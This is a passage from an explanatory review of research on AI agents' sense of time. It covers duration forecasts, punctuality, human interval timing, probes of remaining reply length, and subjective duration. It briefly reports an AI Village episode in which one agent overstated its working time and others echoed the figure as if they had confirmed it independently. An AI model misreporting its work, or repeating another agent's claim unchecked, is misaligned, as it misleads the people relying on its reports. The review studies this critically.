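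This effect depends on the model. GLM-5.3 worked equally long and got the same score on the aircraft task whether its limit was eight or sixteen hours. Working longer can also hurt the result, because some agents kept going after they had produced their best aircraft and submitted a worse one.

### Punctual agents with poor forecasts

Astra's typical deviation was 1.18 when it followed a requested duration but 2.9 when it forecast how long a task would take. An agent can follow a requested duration without knowing how long the task will take, because it can read the clock as it works and stop when enough time has passed. If it finishes early, it can check its work or sleep. To forecast a duration, it has to predict the amount of work and its own speed, which it can't read from a clock.

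Access to a clock is not enough, since Fable had one too. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest, but did not test, that the ability might come from an emphasis on duration instructions in reinforcement learning. A reader's comment on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* mentions theories that OpenAI has begun to use clock time as a budget and to make its agents aware of it, but these are speculation about unpublished training.

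The guess is plausible. Training a small Qwen model on time budgets of seconds made it more punctual, so a model can learn to act on a timer. OpenAI's models also seem to have changed quickly. GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within the first three of its 10 hours in *PostTrainBench*, while Astra used 95% of its time in Cole and colleagues' experiments. But the tasks and harnesses differed, as did much else about the models. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, only one of them with duration instructions, and then ask both to work for an hour.

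## Whether models have a stable sense of duration

GPT-6 Astra is poor at forecasting how long tasks will take, but it may still have a sense of duration, because people who track time well also misjudge how long a job will take.

A model with a stable sense of duration would give longer estimates for things that take longer. Its estimates before and after a task would agree, except where the work went differently than expected. Rewording the question would hardly change its answer, and it would not just repeat a number that happened to be in the transcript. The estimates would not have to be accurate. Someone who always judges ten minutes to be fifteen has a biased but stable sense of time, and can correct for the bias.

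### How people time short intervals

Psychologists often explain human timing with the pacemaker-accumulator model, which Michel Treisman proposed in 1963 and John Gibbon, Russell Church and Warren Meck later developed. In this model, a pacemaker emits pulses and a counter adds them up during an interval. The person then compares the total with totals remembered from earlier intervals. The model describes behaviour well, but researchers dispute whether the brain contains anything like a single pacemaker.

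If the pacemaker emits $r$ pulses a second, an interval of $T$ seconds gives a count of about $rT$. If the pulses came at random and nothing else varied, the count would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{rT}$, and the relative error would be $1/\sqrt{rT}$, which shrinks as intervals get longer. In experiments, however, people's errors grow roughly in proportion to the interval. The model can explain this if the pacemaker's rate varies slightly from one occasion to the next. If the rate varies by 10%, a person will typically be wrong by about one second over a ten-second interval and six seconds over a minute.

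A language model that estimated time by counting its tokens would also make errors that grow in proportion to duration. The tokens would be the pulses, and the generation speed the pacemaker's rate. If the model assumed a speed that was 30% too low, every estimate would be about 43% too long. Proportional errors are therefore not evidence of an inner clock. A better test is a silent wait, during which a person's pacemaker keeps running but a language model generates no tokens.

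People rely less on this kind of timing when they don't know that someone will ask how long an interval lasted. Richard Block and Dan Zakay reviewed experiments on such surprise questions and concluded that people then judge an interval's length largely by what they remember from it. An agent does something similar when it estimates its runtime from the events in its transcript.

### Vierordt's law

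In 1868 the physiologist Karl Vierordt reported that people overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. In *Temporal context calibrates interval timing* (2010), Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen showed that whether people overestimate or underestimate an interval depends on the other intervals in the experiment. Participants reproduced the time between two flashes. The intervals came from one of three overlapping ranges: 494 to 847 milliseconds, 671 to 1,023, or 847 to 1,200. Participants tended to make the 847-millisecond interval too short when it was the longest in its range and too long when it was the shortest.

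Jazayeri and Shadlen explain this as a sensible way to handle noisy measurements. If a measurement is unusually long for the range, noise has probably made it too long, so it helps to move the estimate towards the average. In a simplified version with bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is

$$\hat{T} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the measured interval, $\mu$ is the average of the intervals in the experiment, $\sigma_p$ is their spread and $\sigma_m$ is the measurement noise. With an average of 850 milliseconds, a spread of 100 and noise of 80, a measurement of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 941 milliseconds. Noise grows with duration, so estimates of longer intervals should shift more towards the average, as Jazayeri and Shadlen found.

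Fable 5.1's working times resemble this pattern only superficially. Fable started every run in a fresh session, so it had no earlier requests to average, and it could read a clock, which removes most of the measurement noise. If it mostly works for as long as the task takes, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think, a question that takes it five minutes would produce both errors. Fable would work four times as long as requested when asked for 75 seconds, and only a quarter as long when asked for 20 minutes.

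Their table of individual runs supports this. On one exam question, Fable worked for 8.8 minutes when asked for 1.25, 15.0 when asked for 5, and 10.3 when asked for 20. On 7 of the 18 questions listed, it finished sooner when asked for 20 minutes than when asked for 1.25. A pull towards the average can't explain that. It would make Fable stop too early on long requests, but Fable would still work longer on those than on short ones.

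The flat forecasts on ProgramBench match Vierordt's law more closely. An agent that knows little about a particular program might reasonably guess the usual time for such jobs. If it had learned that time from its own runs, its guess would be near their average. GPT-5.5's usual guess was about four times its average runtime, so that guess must have come from another source.

### Applying the tests

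Across the AgentTime suite, newer agents forecast longer times for tasks that take longer, though they may be recognising types of task rather than judging each one. The small models that Garikaparthi tested did not show this relationship, except for Qwen3-8B, whose thinking mode raised the correlation between its forecasts and actual runtimes to 0.44. Thinking mode also made its underestimates worse, so a model can improve at ranking tasks by duration even as its estimates become less accurate.

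In the six jobs with tools, the models' estimates changed substantially between the start and end of a task. GPT-5 forecast ten minutes for the command-line tool and afterwards estimated that it had taken 30 seconds. For refactoring, its estimate rose from 8 to 31 minutes. Across the six jobs, GPT-5's two estimates typically differed by a factor of 3.4, and GPT-4o's by a factor of about 18.

A large revision would be reasonable if it brought the estimate closer to the truth. GPT-5's typical deviation improved only from about 9 before the work to about 7 after it, while GPT-4o's worsened from about 4 to about 13. A lack of information could explain part of this, since the estimates of AgentTime's agents improved after a task when they could read timestamps.

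The newer models do better when the question changes only slightly, as when "complete" was swapped for "finish". In early tests on ProgramBench, Fable 5's repeated forecasts for a task stayed within a 20% margin in both Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts varied 2.5 times as much.

Numbers an agent has just seen have a stronger effect. In AI Village, an agent that had just seen another agent's time estimate typically gave one within 2 minutes of it. In matched cases where the agent had not seen another's estimate, the difference was 19 minutes. In one episode, an agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

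Copying is not always a mistake. The claim was only about 8% too high, and people also move their estimates towards numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. But three agents reporting the same duration looks like independent confirmation when only one of them did the estimating. A badly wrong number could spread the same way. Researchers could test whether agents check a stated duration before repeating it by planting a false one, such as three hours, in a transcript whose timestamps show one hour. An agent that checks the timestamps would correct the false duration.

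Some of the models Wang and colleagues tested made a related error by relying on token counts in the prompt instead of the timestamps that gave the right answer.

### Internal signals of length and progress

A model might track duration internally without using that information in its answers. Researchers can look for this information by training a linear probe, a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

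Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a reply. They mainly used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts, including mathematics, trivia and counting exercises. One probe read the model's state at the end of the prompt, and another read it at every token of the reply.

Even the probe at the end of the prompt could partly predict the response's length. On the natural-language prompts, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. Some of this information is available from the prompt's length and wording. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, a prediction based on those features achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

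For the probe that ran throughout the reply, Merzouk and colleagues compared its error with two simpler methods. One always guessed the median number of remaining tokens, and the other took the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Prompts | Constant guess | Countdown from the first estimate | Probe at every token |
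|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

On GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA, the model's state while writing contained information that the first estimate lacked, but on MMLU-Pro it added nothing. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt set.

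The signal can also rise in the middle of a reply. Qwen3-4B sometimes writes "Wait" when it reconsiders an answer. At 55 such points, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable tokens. The probe may be detecting that more work is coming, but Merzouk and colleagues note that it may only have learned to respond to the word "Wait".

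When the researchers shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the direction the probe had found, the model's answers to GSM8K questions became longer, and shifting them the opposite way made the answers shorter. The direction therefore affects when the model stops, although they showed this for only one model and one set of questions.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines a related signal, using probes to predict how far a model has got through its reasoning, in ten steps from 0% to 100%. The probes work to some extent, but less well on long reasoning traces. According to the paper, they may partly be detecting the token's position and the expected length, so they don't prove that the model is tracking its progress towards a solution.

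Both signals concern how much text is left, not how much time has passed, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they reflect generation speed or time spent waiting for a tool. An error of 36.6 tokens is about half a second at 80 tokens a second and nearly two seconds at 20. A model that could report such a signal and had access to its generation speed could therefore forecast how long a short reply would take quite well.

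Models may fail to use this information about reply length when they make forecasts. Merzouk and colleagues used a probe to predict reply length from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. This appears to be the same model as Garikaparthi's OLMo3-7B, whose forecasts did not correlate with its runtimes. However, the two studies used different tasks, and a model making a forecast writes an estimate rather than the reply itself. A direct test would be to ask the model for a length in tokens, compare its answer with the probe's prediction, and then push its activations along the probe's direction to see whether its answer changes.

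### Three views of the evidence

Garikaparthi concludes that models have "zero temporal proprioception", meaning that they have no sense of their own running time comparable to people's sense of where their limbs are. He bases this partly on the findings that OLMo3-7B's estimates did not correlate with its runtimes and that models were no better at ordering tasks by duration after doing them. GPT-5's forecasts did correlate with its runtimes, but he thinks this is because it learned which task descriptions usually lead to long replies.

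The evidence better supports a narrower claim than "zero": these models have no access to elapsed seconds unless someone supplies them. A small model's failure is weak evidence about GPT-5, and the pairs of tasks were deliberately hard to tell apart. The probe results also suggest that small models have information about the length of their replies, which is part of what they would need to estimate duration.

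Wang and colleagues take the opposite view and attribute "certain awareness of time passage" to models, based on their results for judging replies, answering urgently and racing to the bomb. They acknowledge that models may merely associate "quick" with "brief", which could also explain the last two results, and say that separating the explanations would need further experiments. One possible experiment is to tell the model how fast it generates text and give it ten seconds to answer. It should write up to 100 tokens if told it generates 10 tokens a second, and up to 1,000 if told it generates 100. A model that only associates "quick" with "brief" would shorten its answer by about the same amount in both cases.

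A third view is that models don't need an inner sense of time if they can read clocks and logs. People also use clocks when they have to work for exactly an hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's approach comes closest to this view. Astra's punctuality suggests that this approach can work very well.

The weakness of relying on a clock is that the agent has to know when to check it. Someone cooking without a timer may not know whether 25 or 35 minutes have passed, but will usually look at a clock before two hours are up. Fable reasoned for ten minutes on a 75-second request before checking the clock. Even a rough sense of duration, too imprecise for deciding when to stop, would have been enough to prompt an earlier check.

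### Seconds, computation and experience

So far, duration has meant seconds on an outside clock, but it can also mean how long something seems to last. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine an upload, a simulation of a particular human brain, running a thousand times faster than the original. If the upload is conscious, a second in the outside world would seem to it like about 17 minutes.

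Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example to ask which kind of duration matters morally. If a court sentences the upload to four years in prison, four years of outside time would feel like thousands of years to the upload, while four years of its subjective time would pass in about a day and a half on an outside clock. They argue that where the length of an experience matters in itself, the relevant length is the subjective one.

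This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. An upload goes through the same steps as a human brain, so the brain provides a standard for how long those steps would normally feel. A language model doesn't reproduce a brain's steps, so even if it were conscious, nothing in the example would determine whether a token corresponds to a millisecond or a minute of experience.

Measuring duration by computation seems to avoid this problem, because the same work has the same length at 20 or 80 tokens a second, and the days between two of the user's messages add nothing. But the length depends on how the computation is counted. A model writes 4,000 tokens in roughly 4,000 successive steps, yet it can read a 4,000-token document largely in parallel. Reading and writing are equally long when measured in tokens, but writing is far longer when measured in successive steps.

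It is also disputed whether the length of an experience can be measured by the amount of computation or mental activity involved. A busy afternoon may involve more mental activity than a dull one and still seem shorter. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), Andreas Mogensen argues that no available account of subjective duration makes it plausible that subjective duration determines how good or bad an experience is for someone. If he is right, a faster upload would not necessarily suffer more each second, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle would need a different defence.

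It is also unclear whether a system that runs in separate turns would experience one turn as continuous with the next or each turn as a separate experience. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan considers what subjective time could mean for such systems and concludes that the question strains the ordinary language of consciousness.

Whether a model feels time pass is a separate question from whether it estimates time correctly. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, in *Time and the Observer* (1992), distinguish the time at which the brain represents something from the time it represents. A thought about a long period can be brief, and a model can write "three weeks" in a fraction of a second. The phrase is evidence of how the model represents duration, but not of how long anything felt.

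People clearly have experiences, but their reports of them can be wrong. Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman (2007) dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net. On average, the volunteers estimated that their own falls lasted 36% longer than other people's. They also wore a display with numbers that flickered too fast to read under normal conditions, and they could not read it any better while falling. The researchers concluded that the falls seemed longer in memory, not that the volunteers had perceived the world at a faster rate.

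The same caution applies to models. Wrong time estimates would count against a model having experiences only if they were more likely without experience than with it:

$$\frac{P(\text{experience} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{no experience} \mid \text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{experience})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{no experience})} \times \frac{P(\text{experience})}{P(\text{no experience})}$$

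The first fraction on the right is probably close to 1. A model without experience would misjudge durations because it doesn't know its generation speed. A model with experience would probably misjudge them too, unless its experience tracked an outside clock and also shaped its answers. Correct estimates are no more informative, because a model can copy them from a timestamp.
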